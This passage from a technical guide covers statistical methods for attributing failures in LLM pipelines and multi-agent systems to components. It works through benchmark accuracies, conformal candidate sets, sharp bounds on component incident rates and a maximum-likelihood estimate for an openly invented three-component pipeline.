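Two methods from autumn 2026 have some of the strongest reported results on the older Who&When benchmark. EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, traces how an error spreads from step to step, then uses a language model to judge which correction would have made the task succeed. *CoLFA* selects the steps that contributed to the final result and presents them together. It also covers LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps.

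| Benchmark and method | Correct answer supplied? | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, full traces, static | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces, static | No | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant, no inputs or metadata, static | Yes | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces with replay | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems, EMFA | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
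| Who&When, automatically built systems, EMFA | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, all runs, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The figures with the correct answer supplied are probably the better guide for confirmed incidents, because a reviewer who has confirmed that an answer was wrong often knows the right one. Complete records also help. On TraceElephant, adding inputs and metadata raised component accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

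TraceElephant's main results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might do better, though the gain may be small for methods that already organise the evidence well. On Who&When, *CoLFA* found the right component in 66.3% of runs with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash and 69.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, while step accuracy stayed at about 46%. The stronger model helped much more when it read the whole run at once, raising step accuracy from 10% to 28%.

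*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on the internal activations that a language model produces as it reads a failed run, and uses it to rank the steps. It put the right step first more often than any other method tested on four benchmarks, including TraceElephant. Its lead over the next-best method was 5.7 percentage points on Who&When's automatically built systems and 9.2 on the hand-built ones. A ranking is more useful than a single pick for building a candidate set, because the analyst can see which other steps came close.

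Component accuracy can overstate how well a method locates failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction may name the right agent but the wrong step, since the same agent often acts several times. On TraceElephant, the best static method made this error in about 36% of failures. In those cases, an engineer who followed the method's explanation might look in the wrong place.

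The labels used for scoring are also uncertain. TraceElephant's annotators at first agreed less on the step than on the component (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 against 0.72). *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro, a related benchmark, have several acceptable attributions. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for this by counting a prediction as correct if it matches any accepted answer.

### Why a machine's label is not a fact

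A single label is a candidate set of one, which rules out every other component without positive evidence. At TraceElephant's accuracy, about a third of such sets would omit the responsible component, which is the harmful kind of mistake.

The mistakes probably lean one way, so fewer of them would cancel out in a tally than if they were random. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that later steps inherit earlier mistakes and may look more faulty than the step that caused them, so methods that score each step separately tend to pick later ones. TraceElephant's results for Magentic-One, the system with a fixed team, fit this explanation. The method found the decisive step in 8% of failures that began early in a run, 19% of those that began in the middle and 52% of those that began near the end. In a pipeline, this bias would tend to attribute the retriever's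 failures to the language model.

An analyst cannot judge from a labelling method's accuracy alone whether its incident counts for each component are right. Suppose the retriever and the language model each cause 50 incidents, and two labelling methods are both 66% accurate. The first method labels 33 of each component's incidents correctly and assigns the other 17 to the wrong component. These errors cancel, so it correctly counts 50 incidents for each. The second method labels all 50 of the model's incidents correctly but only 16 of the retriever's, so it counts 84 incidents for the model and 16 for the retriever.

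*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) raises a more basic objection to labels that come from reading a log. It argues that no reader of a finished run, human or machine, can distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. It proposes testing a suspected cause by restoring the system to an earlier state and continuing with a history that differs only in that cause. Many methods described as counterfactual never do this. For example, EMFA's final check is a language model's judgement of what a correction would have achieved.

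TraceElephant's replay method reruns part of the system. It picks up to three suspected steps, changes the request at each so that the agent should avoid the suspected error, and checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% but hardly changed component accuracy. Because the replay stops after three steps, it can show that behaviour improved locally but not that the task would have succeeded. Repeated reruns to the end of the task are stronger evidence for an incident record.

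Machine labels are still useful for deciding which incidents and steps to examine first. The analyst can store each label in its own field, with the name and version of the method that produced it, and leave the candidate set unchanged until someone finds evidence for removing a component. The analyst should also record whether the label marks the origin of the error or the decisive error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats these as answers to different questions.

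### Sets with a chosen probability of being right

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, adapted it to failed runs of AI agents. Their method returns an unbroken run of steps rather than a single step. One version, suited to errors that tend to come early, works as follows:

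1. Collect failures whose decisive error people have already labelled. Suppose there are nine.
2. Have a language model score every step from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be the decisive error.
3. For each labelled failure, add up the scores from the first step through the true decisive error, and divide by the number of steps in the whole run.
4. Sort the nine results and choose a threshold. With n labelled failures and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a probability of 80%, α is 0.2, so the threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine. Suppose it is 0.30.
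5. For a new failure, add up the scores from the first step in the same way, and keep steps for as long as the total, divided by the length of the run, is no more than 0.30.

Suppose the new failure has five steps:

| Step | Component | Score | Running total ÷ 5 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retriever | 0.2 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 | Language model | 0.9 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 3 | Retriever | 0.3 | 0.28 | Yes |
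| 4 | Tool caller | 0.6 | 0.40 | No |
| 5 | Language model | 0.5 | 0.50 | No |

The last task is to map the kept steps to components. Every component that acted in a kept step is a candidate, so the candidates here are the retriever and the language model. If the kept steps include the decisive error, the candidate set includes the responsible component. The probability that the set includes the responsible component is therefore at least as high as the probability that the kept steps include the decisive error.

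The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, though poor scores make the sets larger. If the new failure is of the same kind as the nine labelled ones, its result from step 3 is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the method keeps the decisive error. In general, the probability of keeping the decisive error is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), assuming no ties.

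In practice, the sets are large. At a target of 80%, the best version removed only about 31% of the steps in an average Who&When run. In a run of 50 steps, about 35 would still be suspects, and in a pipeline with three components those steps would often involve all three. On artificial data in which most errors came early, the same version removed 59% to 71% of the steps.

Much of this narrowing comes from knowing where errors usually occur rather than from recognising the error itself. On artificial mathematics problems, the simplest scoring model picked the decisive step 11.0% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing (11.8%), while a specially trained model picked it 73.1% of the time. Yet on one set of runs where most errors came early, the method removed 64% of steps using the simplest model's scores and 65% using the trained model's.

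The guarantee is an average over all failures, which is a problem for estimating the rates of individual components. Suppose 80 of every 100 decisive errors occur in the first half of a run and 20 occur in the last step, where the language model writes the answer. A method that always returned the first half would include the decisive error 80% of the time but miss every error in the last step. If the language model acted only in that step, the candidate sets would omit it every time it was responsible. Calibrating separately on each component's failures would give each component its own guarantee, but this needs enough labelled failures for each. The minimum is four for an 80% guarantee and 19 for a 95% guarantee, and sets based on so few would be very unstable.

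The guarantee no longer holds when new failures differ from the labelled ones. An update to the language model, a new index or a change in what users ask could cause this, so the analyst should recalibrate after major changes. People also tend to label the failures that are easiest to trace. Masked incidents are almost by definition harder to trace, so a threshold calibrated on identified incidents may not hold for them. The labelled failures should therefore come from a random sample of all incidents, including difficult ones. The method also assumes that each run has one decisive error, that the labels are right and that the log contains the step where the error occurred.

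With a coverage target of 80%, about 12 of 60 candidate sets could miss the responsible component even when the guarantee holds. The analyst should record conformal sets separately from sets built on positive evidence, so that calculations can account for these misses.

### The invented pipeline's 60 incidents

The invented pipeline's candidate sets use only positive evidence. Most of the 60 original reports did not mention components, but reviewers then checked the logs, which held the retrieved documents, the tool results, both or neither. The table shows the results, using invented numbers. Every set is assumed to contain the responsible component.

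| Candidate set | Incidents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever only | 6 | The tool results were correct, and the answer followed from the documents |
| Language model only | 12 | The documents and tool results were correct |
| Tool caller only | 4 | The documents were correct, and the answer followed from the tool results |
| Retriever or language model | 14 | The tool results were correct, but the log lacked the documents |
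| Language model or tool caller | 8 | The documents were correct, but the log lacked the tool results |
| Any of the three | 16 | Nothing in the log cleared a component |
| Total | 60 | |

A reviewer can identify the responsible component from the logs in 22 incidents, and the other 38 remain masked. No incident has the candidate set "retriever or tool caller", because a reviewer can rule out the language model only by seeing everything it received, including the documents and the tool results. A reviewer who has those can also check the retriever and the tool caller.

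## Computing bounds from the candidate sets

Six of the invented pipeline's 60 incidents have the retriever as their only candidate, so the retriever caused at least six. Another 30 have candidate sets that include the retriever and at least one other component. The retriever may have caused all, some or none of these. It cannot have caused the remaining 24, because their sets exclude it. It therefore caused between 6 and 36 incidents in 200,000 requests, or between 3 and 18 per 100,000.

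The same count works for any component. Let n(S) be the number of incidents whose candidate set is S, and let N(j) be the unknown number of incidents that component j caused. Then

n({j}) ≤ N(j) ≤ the sum of n(S) over every set S that contains j.

Dividing all three terms by exposure gives the bounds on the component's rate.

| Component | Identified incidents | Masked incidents that include it | Bounds on incidents | Bounds per 100,000 requests |
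|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 6 | 14 + 16 = 30 | 6 to 36 | 3 to 18 |
| Language model | 12 | 14 + 8 + 16 = 38 | 12 to 50 | 6 to 25 |
| Tool caller | 4 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 4 to 28 | 2 to 14 |

### What the bounds assume

The bounds are valid only if each incident has exactly one responsible component and that component is in the incident's candidate set. The second condition also requires a complete list of components.

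The bounds hold whether or not the components fail independently or at a steady rate, because they are computed only from counts of incidents that have already happened. Even if the retriever got much worse halfway through the period, its average rate over the period would still lie between 3 and 18.

The bounds are also correct without a model of how masking arises, whereas point estimates usually rely on symmetric masking or a similar assumption, which can fail. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis with causes of failure missing* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes HIV care programmes in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania that try to trace patients who stop attending. Patients the programmes cannot find may be more likely to have died than those they find, and the records alone cannot be used to tell whether they are.

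The closest precedent in reliability engineering is Troffaes and Coolen's *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*. They study a two-component system that fails only when both components fail, and some of their test records cover only one component. They consider every way of completing the records, which protects the result even against slanted data, such as when someone tests one component only when the other has not failed, to make the tested component look better.

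### Why both ends can be reached

These bounds are as narrow as the reports allow, a property that economists call *sharpness*. Proving this only requires describing, for each bound, a history consistent with the reports in which the component's incident rate equals that bound.

The upper end of the retriever's range is 36 incidents, the number whose candidate sets include it. Assigning all 36 to the retriever, and each of the other 24 to any member of its own set, is consistent with all 60 reports. No method can therefore rule out 36 without more evidence or a further assumption.

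The retriever's lowest possible count is six, its number of identified incidents. Each of the 30 masked incidents that include it has at least one other suspect, so other components could have caused all 30 without contradicting any report. These incidents can be moved from the retriever to other suspects one at a time, so every whole number from 6 to 36 is possible.

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, proves the same kind of result for missing data. In one example, from the economist Charles Manski, researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to see who has a home, but they cannot find everyone. Suppose they find 60 of 100 people, and 30 of those have homes. The share of the whole sample with homes is then between 30%, if none of the missing people has a home, and 70%, if all of them do. Candidate sets extend this idea to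 reports that rule out some components without identifying the one that failed.

### Which combinations of rates are possible

The three upper ends cannot all be the true counts, because they add up to 114 incidents and there were only 60. The three lower ends cannot all be the true counts either, because they add up to only 22. If the retriever caused 36 incidents, the other 24 consist of 12 traced to the language model, 4 traced to the tool caller and 8 masked between those two. The model then caused between 12 and 20, and the tool caller between 4 and 12. If the model caused 50, the retriever must have caused exactly 6 and the tool caller exactly 4.

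With three components, any whole-number split of the 60 incidents is possible if it keeps each component within its own bounds. With four components, a split can meet this condition and still be impossible. Suppose a pipeline with an added answer checker has 20 incidents. In ten of them, the component that failed is either the retriever or the model, and in the other ten it is either the tool caller or the checker. Each component's bounds are therefore 0 and 10. Assigning 10 incidents each to the retriever and the model, and none to the other two, stays within all the bounds and adds up to 20, but it is impossible because the tool caller and the checker must account for ten incidents between them.

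The missing condition is that any group of components must have caused at least as many incidents as there are candidate sets containing only its members. In the four-component example, the tool caller and the checker must together have caused at least ten incidents.

This condition is a form of Artstein's inequality, from the mathematics of random sets. *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences* (2023) uses it to find every probability distribution compatible with data in the form of sets. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) relies on the converse, that any distribution satisfying all the inequalities can arise by choosing one member from each set. Together, the inequality and its converse mean that a split of incidents is possible exactly when it satisfies the condition for every group.

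Molinari illustrates the same trap with a data set in which a third of the values are missing. A proposed distribution stays within the correct bounds at every point, yet it places only one-ninth of all values between 1 and 2. Observed values in that range already make up two-ninths of the total, so the distribution is impossible.

The statistical theory behind these counts goes back to *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967), which links each outcome to a set of possibilities instead of a single one. If an analyst picks one of the 60 incidents at random, the *lower probability* that the retriever caused it is 6/60, or 10%, the share of candidate sets that contain only the retriever. The *upper probability* is 36/60, or 60%, the share of sets that include the retriever. For a group of components, the lower probability is the share of sets that lie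 entirely inside the group, and the upper probability is the share that contain at least one of its members.

### Bounds for groups and differences

Suppose one team maintains both the retriever and the language model. The candidate sets of 6 + 12 + 14 = 32 incidents contain only these components, and the sets of 56 incidents include at least one of them. The team's components therefore caused between 32 and 56 incidents, or 16 to 28 per 100,000 requests. The team is responsible for more than half of all incidents, although reviewers traced only 18 incidents to a single one of its components.

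Adding the two separate ranges would give 18 to 86. The lower figure omits the 14 incidents masked between the retriever and the model, each of which must belong to one or the other. The upper figure counts 30 incidents twice.

| Group | Incidents with sets entirely inside it | Incidents with sets that overlap it | Bounds per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and language model | 32 | 56 | 16 to 28 |
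| Language model and tool caller | 24 | 54 | 12 to 27 |
| Retriever and tool caller | 10 | 48 | 5 to 24 |

An analyst may also want to know which of two components caused more incidents. The model may have caused up to 44 more incidents than the retriever (50 − 6 = 44) or up to 24 fewer (12 − 36 = −24). The difference in their rates is therefore between −12 and +22 per 100,000 requests, so the analyst can't tell from the reports which component caused more incidents.

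Simple subtraction works here because a single history can assign the model every incident it could have caused and the retriever only its identified ones. The same subtraction gives −16 to +46 for the model minus the tool caller, and −22 to +32 for the retriever minus the tool caller. None of the three pairs can be ranked, because showing that one component caused more incidents than another would require its identified incidents to outnumber all the incidents whose sets include the other.

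The same approach works for any total in which each component's incidents have a fixed weight. To find the maximum, assign each incident to the suspect with the highest weight. To find the minimum, assign it to the one with the lowest. For example, suppose that repairs take five hours for a retriever incident, two for a model incident and one for a tool-caller incident. The maximum is then

(6 × 5) + (12 × 2) + (4 × 1) + (14 × 5) + (8 × 2) + (16 × 5) = 224 hours.

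The minimum is 110 hours. Multiplying each of the three upper bounds by its component's repair time and adding the results would give 308 hours, which is impossible.

### When the logs never name a component

If no log had ruled out any component, each component's rate could be anything from zero to the full system rate of 30 per 100,000 requests.

Even these bounds imply that no component has a rate above 30, at most one has a rate above 15, and at least one has a rate of 10 or more. If a safety reviewer's limit for the tool caller is 40 per 100,000, no investigation is needed to show that the tool caller meets it. This remains true after allowing for chance, since the 95% upper limit for the whole system is about 39. Showing that the tool caller meets a limit of 20 would require more evidence.

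Evidence can narrow the bounds without identifying the component that failed in any incident. Suppose we could use the logs to rule out one of the three components in each incident, and each possible pair of remaining candidates accounted for 20 incidents. Each component's lower bound would still be zero, but its upper bound would fall from 60 incidents to 40, or 20 per 100,000 requests.

*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) warns that bounds without further assumptions are often too wide to be very useful when a lot of data is missing. The bounds for the invented pipeline are only partly useful. They show that the tool caller caused at most 28 of the 60 incidents, which is less than half, but either the retriever or the model could have caused most of them.

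### Allowing for chance

The bounds so far describe the 60 incidents that happened. Estimating the underlying rates also requires an allowance for chance.

One method places a confidence limit outside each end of the range. It treats the two counts as Poisson counts, the standard model for events that occur independently. The exact lower limit is the average number of incidents at which a count of 6 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The exact upper limit is the average at which a count of 36 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. CDC's table for death counts, *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*, provides the multipliers, which give limits of 6 × 0.367 = 2.2 and 36 × 1.384 = 49.8 incidents, or 1.1 to 24.9 per 100,000 requests.

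Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the interval contains the whole underlying range at least 95% of the time. The retriever's true rate is a single point somewhere in that range, so the interval is at least as likely to contain it. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, drew attention to this distinction between containing the whole range and containing the true value.

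An analyst who only needs to cover the true rate can therefore use a narrower interval. If the retriever's true rate is at the upper end of its range, the interval's upper limit could fall below it, but the lower limit is so far away that it almost certainly won't be above it. If the true rate is at the lower end, only the lower limit matters. Since only one limit could plausibly be wrong in either case, each can have a 5% chance of error instead of 2.5%. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) notes that a 90% interval for the range is a 95% interval for the true value.

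The table gives both intervals for the invented pipeline, per 100,000 requests.

| Component | Bounds | 95% interval for the whole range | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 3 to 18 | 1.1 to 24.9 | 1.3 to 23.8 |
| Language model | 6 to 25 | 3.1 to 33.0 | 3.5 to 31.6 |
| Tool caller | 2 to 14 | 0.5 to 20.2 | 0.7 to 19.2 |

The shortcut fails when the range is narrow. With no masking, the two ends of the range would coincide and the true rate could fall outside the interval on either side, so coverage would be only 90%. The interval would also be narrower than the ordinary 95% interval for fully identified data, even though masking cannot make an estimate more precise.

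Imbens and Manski correct this by letting the allowance depend on the width of the range. They add C standard errors at each end, where C satisfies

Φ(C + w) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and w is the width of the range divided by the larger of the standard errors at the two ends. With no masking, w is 0 and C is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. C falls to about 1.77 when w is 0.5, and approaches 1.64 as w grows. The retriever's range is 30 incidents wide and its larger standard error is about √36 = 6, so w is 5 and the shortcut is safe.

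Stoye found that this correction requires the estimate of the width to become extremely precise as the true width approaches zero, an assumption that Imbens and Manski had not noticed. Stoye confirmed that averages with missing data meet this condition, and proposed other intervals for cases that don't. Masked incident counts should meet it too, because if masking never occurs, the lower and upper bounds are always equal.

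Imbens and Manski say the choice between the two intervals depends on the application. An interval for the whole range suits published bounds that other people will combine with their own assumptions. Bakoyannis and colleagues use this kind to cover the results under every missing-data assumption they consider. An interval for the true rate suits someone who only wants to know how often one component fails. With either kind, each of the three intervals has a 5% chance of missing its target, so the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 15%.

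For the invented pipeline, the choice matters less than the masking. With ten times as many requests and incidents and the same proportions masked, the retriever's interval for the whole range would narrow only from 1.1–24.9 to about 2.3–20.0.

### When some candidate sets are wrong

These calculations assume that every candidate set contains the responsible component. If the analyst has a firm upper limit on how many sets omit it, the bounds are easy to correct.

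Suppose at most 10% of the invented pipeline's sets, or 6 of 60, omit the responsible component. All six incidents traced to the retriever could be among the errors, so its lower bound falls to 0. The retriever could also have caused up to six of the 24 incidents whose sets exclude it, so its upper bound rises to 42. Its incident rate is then between 0 and 21 per 100,000 requests.

If at most k sets are wrong, the analyst subtracts k from the lower count, stopping at zero, and adds k to the upper count, stopping at the total number of incidents. With k = 6, the model's range becomes 6 to 56 incidents and the tool caller's becomes 0 to 34. The model's lower bound stays above zero because its 12 identified incidents outnumber the possible errors.

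If reviewers have double-checked all 22 identified incidents and any errors must be among the masked ones, the retriever's lower bound stays at 6. Its upper bound is still 42, because six of the eight incidents masked between the model and the tool caller could be the retriever's. An analyst with limited time could therefore keep all three lower bounds from falling by checking the identified incidents first.

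The conformal method of Feng and colleagues does not guarantee such a cap, which would be 12 of the 60 sets at the method's 80% target. Its guarantee is an average over many possible sets of labelled failures and many new failures. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues checked it by averaging over 1,000 random divisions of the data. An analyst has only one set of labelled failures and one batch of incidents, and either could be unrepresentative by chance.

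If each of the 60 incidents had a candidate set with exactly a 20% chance of missing the decisive error, independently of the others, there would be a 42% chance of more than 12 misses and a 4% chance of more than 17. The threshold adds uncertainty because it is set from a limited number of labelled failures. With only nine, as in the earlier worked example, there is about a 20% chance that the threshold will cover fewer than 70% of future failures. At 70% coverage, the analyst should expect 18 misses in 60. With 99 labelled failures, the chance of coverage below 70% falls to about 1%.

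The correction makes the bounds much wider even if there are exactly 12 misses. If the invented pipeline's sets had come from a conformal method, the retriever's range would become 0 to 48 incidents. The model's would become 0 to 60, which gives no information about the model. With 17 misses, the retriever's upper bound would rise to 53.

### Predicting the cause of the next failure

Another method, nonparametric predictive inference, gives a lower and an upper value for the probability that the next failure will have a particular cause. It can allow for causes that nobody has seen yet. Its main assumption is that the next failure is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

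Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, explain the method with a wheel and a spinning arrow. Each cause occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. Each of the n past failures is a line where the arrow stopped, and the lines divide the wheel into n slices. The next spin is equally likely to land in any slice. If a cause has produced m failures, its m lines are next to each other, and the m − 1 slices between them must belong to it. The slice on each side might also belong to it. The probability that it causes the next failure is therefore between (m − 1)/n and (m + 1)/n.

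Suppose a full investigation traced 20 of the invented pipeline's 60 incidents to the retriever, 30 to the model and 10 to the tool caller. The probability that the retriever causes the next incident would be between 19/60 and 21/60, or 32% to 35%. The probability that the next incident has a cause not yet seen would be between zero and 5%. The upper bound is the number of causes seen so far divided by the number of incidents, or 3/60.

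The method requires the cause of every past failure to be known with certainty, so it can't use masked incidents directly. It can instead be applied to every possible way of resolving them. The retriever's count could be anything from 6 to 36, so its probability would be between 5/60 and 37/60, or 8% to 62%. Applying the method to the 22 identified incidents alone would give 23% to 32%, but this is less safe because it assumes that the other 38 had similar causes.

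Troffaes and Coolen's formula gives almost the same bounds. It adds a small number of imaginary observations, s, to represent prior ignorance. The lower bound attributes none of them to the retriever, and the upper bound attributes all of them to it. With s = 1, the range is 6/61 to 37/61, or 10% to 61%.

Other versions use the time at which each failure occurred. Maturi, Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen (2010), in *Nonparametric predictive inference for competing risks*, developed one for units that can fail in several ways, which they call failure modes. They assume that the modes are independent, which the bounds from candidate sets do not require. Coolen-Maturi and Coolen, in *Unobserved, re-defined, unknown or removed failure modes in competing risks*, extended it to modes that have not yet caused a failure. If all n units have failed from other causes, the probability that such a mode causes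 the next failure is between zero and

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)) / (n + 1).

The upper value is 24.5% after 12 failures and 7.7% after 60. It is the same for a mode that engineers have listed as for one nobody has thought of. The lower value remains zero because the data never provide strong evidence that further modes must exist, as *Non-parametric prediction of unobserved failure modes* (Coolen, 2007) explains.

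Coolen-Maturi and Coolen illustrate the method with 12 small electrical appliances that ran until they failed. Failure mode 9 caused four of the failures. When they combine all the other modes into one group, the probability that mode 9 causes the next failure is between 23.7% and 48.1%. Allowing for one unknown mode reduces the lower bound to 19.0% and leaves the upper bound unchanged. Dividing the other modes more finely has a similar effect, and with four groups in total, the lower bound for mode 9 is 15.7%.

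For a pipeline with masked incidents, 7.7% would be too low a ceiling for an unlisted cause. The formula counts all 60 failures as evidence against such a cause because it assumes that each is known to have had another cause. In the invented pipeline, only the 22 identified incidents provide that evidence. An analyst who suspects an unlisted cause can add "other" to the candidate sets of the 38 masked incidents. The bounds for the three named components stay the same, and "other" has a range of 0 to 38 incidents, or up to 19 per 100,000 requests.

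## Computing a point estimate and checking what it assumes

Based on the reports from the invented pipeline, the retriever could account for anywhere from 6 to 36 of the 60 incidents. To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume something about how 38 of the incidents came to be masked. If masking is symmetric, the best-fitting figures are 12.8 incidents for the retriever, 40.1 for the language model and 7.1 for the tool caller. A simpler method, which scales the 22 identified incidents up to 60, gives 16.4, 32.7 and 10.9.

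### The likelihood and its three conditions

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown rates. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the set of rates that makes this probability highest.

Let λ(j) be the incident rate of component j, E the exposure, and P(S | j) the probability that an incident caused by component j ends up with candidate set S. The expected number of incidents with set S is

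E × the sum, over every component j, of λ(j) × P(S | j).

Three components have seven possible candidate sets, so this formula contains 21 masking probabilities as well as the three rates. Seven counts cannot determine so many unknowns. Towell sets out three conditions that together remove the masking probabilities from the problem. These conditions go back to Miyakawa's work in the 1980s.

One condition is that the candidate set always contains the responsible component. P(S | j) is then zero for every component outside S, and the sum needs to cover only the members of S. The condition holds if reviewers clear a component only after finding its logged output correct, but it fails if something outside the list of components can cause an incident. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an example from the Who&When benchmark, where the model provider's content filter stopped the central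 planner in 26 of the 58 runs by the benchmark's hand-built system. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Each of the benchmark's labels has to be an agent, and in 21 of 25 such runs it is an agent other than the planner. When the filter caused the failure, no set of agents can contain the cause.

Symmetric masking is the condition that P(S | j) has the same value, β(S), for every member of S. The expected count becomes

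E × β(S) × the sum of λ(j) over the members of S.

Suppose a pipeline saves full logs for a random 30% of requests. Reviewers can identify the responsible component whenever they have a log, and otherwise suspect all three components. An incident then has a 70% chance of ending up with the three-member set whichever component caused it, so masking is symmetric. Now suppose the tool caller writes an error code that identifies it for half of its failures. Its failures are then half as likely as the model's to end up with the three-member set, so masking is no longer symmetric.

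The remaining condition is that β(S) does not depend on the rates. It is then a constant factor that does not change where the likelihood peaks, so the analyst can drop it. Log settings that a team fixed before launch meet this condition. A team that saves more logs when the system's incident rate is high breaks it, because the share of masked incidents then carries information about the rate. According to Towell, the analyst must then model that dependence. This requirement seems stricter than necessary when there are many incidents, because dropping β(S) loses some information but does not bias the estimates as long as the other two conditions hold.

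With all three conditions in place, and incidents that occur independently at constant rates, the likelihood is proportional to

e^(−E × the sum of all the rates) × the product, over every set S, of (the sum of the rates in S)^n(S),

where n(S) is again the number of incidents with candidate set S. For the invented pipeline, let r, m and t be the rates of the retriever, the model and the tool caller per 100,000 requests. The exposure is 2 in these units, which gives

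e^(−2(r + m + t)) × r⁶ × m¹² × t⁴ × (r + m)¹⁴ × (m + t)⁸ × (r + m + t)¹⁶.

This formula uses only the counts and the exposure. Towell proves the equivalent result for hardware in *Statistical Inference for Series Systems from Masked Failure Time Data*. When rates are constant, the candidate-set counts and the average time to failure contain all the information in the data about the rates. A pipeline operator who never recorded the time of each incident therefore loses no information about the rates, provided that they are constant.

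### Splitting the masked incidents

The rates that maximise this formula have no simple expression, but a short loop finds them:

1. Start with any positive rates, such as equal ones.
2. Split each masked incident among its candidates in proportion to the current rates.
3. Add each component's shares to its identified incidents.
4. Use the totals as the new rates, and repeat until they stop changing.

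If the starting rates are equal, the retriever gets its 6 identified incidents, half of the 14 it shares with the model, and a third of the 16 with three candidates, for a total of 18.3. The model's total is 28.3, so in the next round the retriever gets 39% of the 14 shared incidents instead of half.

| Round | Retriever | Language model | Tool caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
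| 1 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 33.5 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 36.5 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 39.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 40.1 | 7.1 |

Further rounds change nothing in the first decimal place. Dividing by the exposure gives 6.4, 20.1 and 3.5 incidents per 100,000 requests.

With constant rates, the likelihood has no local maximum below the global one, so the loop reaches the same estimates from any starting point, with two exceptions. A component with no identified incidents stays at zero if its rate starts there, because the loop never assigns it a share of any incident. If the data cannot separate two components, the split between them depends on the starting point.

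### Why scaling up the identified incidents gives a different answer

The retriever caused six of the 22 identified incidents. Applying that proportion to all 60 incidents gives an estimate of 16.4. This calculation assumes that reviewers were equally likely to identify the cause of an incident whichever component was responsible. Symmetric masking does not imply equal identification rates. The model belongs to both two-member sets, "retriever or model" and "model or tool caller", so its failures can be masked in more ways. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, reviewers identified the cause of 47% of the retriever's incidents and 56% of the tool caller's, but only 30% of the model's. The model therefore accounts for a larger share of the masked incidents than of the identified ones.

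If gaps in the logs are unrelated to which component failed, the right answer depends on how reviewers usually handle incomplete logs. When a log contains plainly wrong documents but is missing the tool results, a reviewer might do one of two things.

- The reviewer tracks down the missing tool results, finds them correct, and traces the incident to the retriever. If reviewers always do this, masking is symmetric and the estimate of 12.8 is sound.
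- The reviewer stops. Nothing in the log clears any component, so the incident joins the 16 with three candidates. A model failure with the same gap in its log would not end up there, because the documents would be correct and would clear the retriever. Symmetry therefore fails. But reviewers now identify the cause only when the log is complete, which is equally likely for all three components, so 16.4 is the sound estimate.

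Both accounts reproduce the six counts exactly, so no statistical test on the counts can distinguish them. Rereading the logs of the 16 fully masked incidents could, because if reviewers stopped early, about six of those logs should contain one record that is plainly wrong.

### Standard errors

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically vary by chance. It comes from how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. For each pair of components j and k, the analyst adds up

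n(S) / (the sum of the rates in S)²

over every candidate set that contains both. These sums form a square table with one row and one column per component. Inverting the table as a matrix gives the variances on its diagonal, and the standard errors are their square roots.

The arithmetic is easier in incidents than in rates. The retriever's own entry in the table is 6/12.8² + 14/52.9² + 16/60² = 0.046. If the other two rates were known, the retriever's standard error would be 1/√0.046, or 4.7 incidents. Inverting the whole table accounts for the uncertainty in those rates and raises the standard error to 4.9.

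| Component | Estimated incidents | Standard error | Standard error with every cause known | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 12.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.0 to 13.5 |
| Language model | 40.1 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 20.1 | 13.9 to 28.9 |
| Tool caller | 7.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 to 9.2 |

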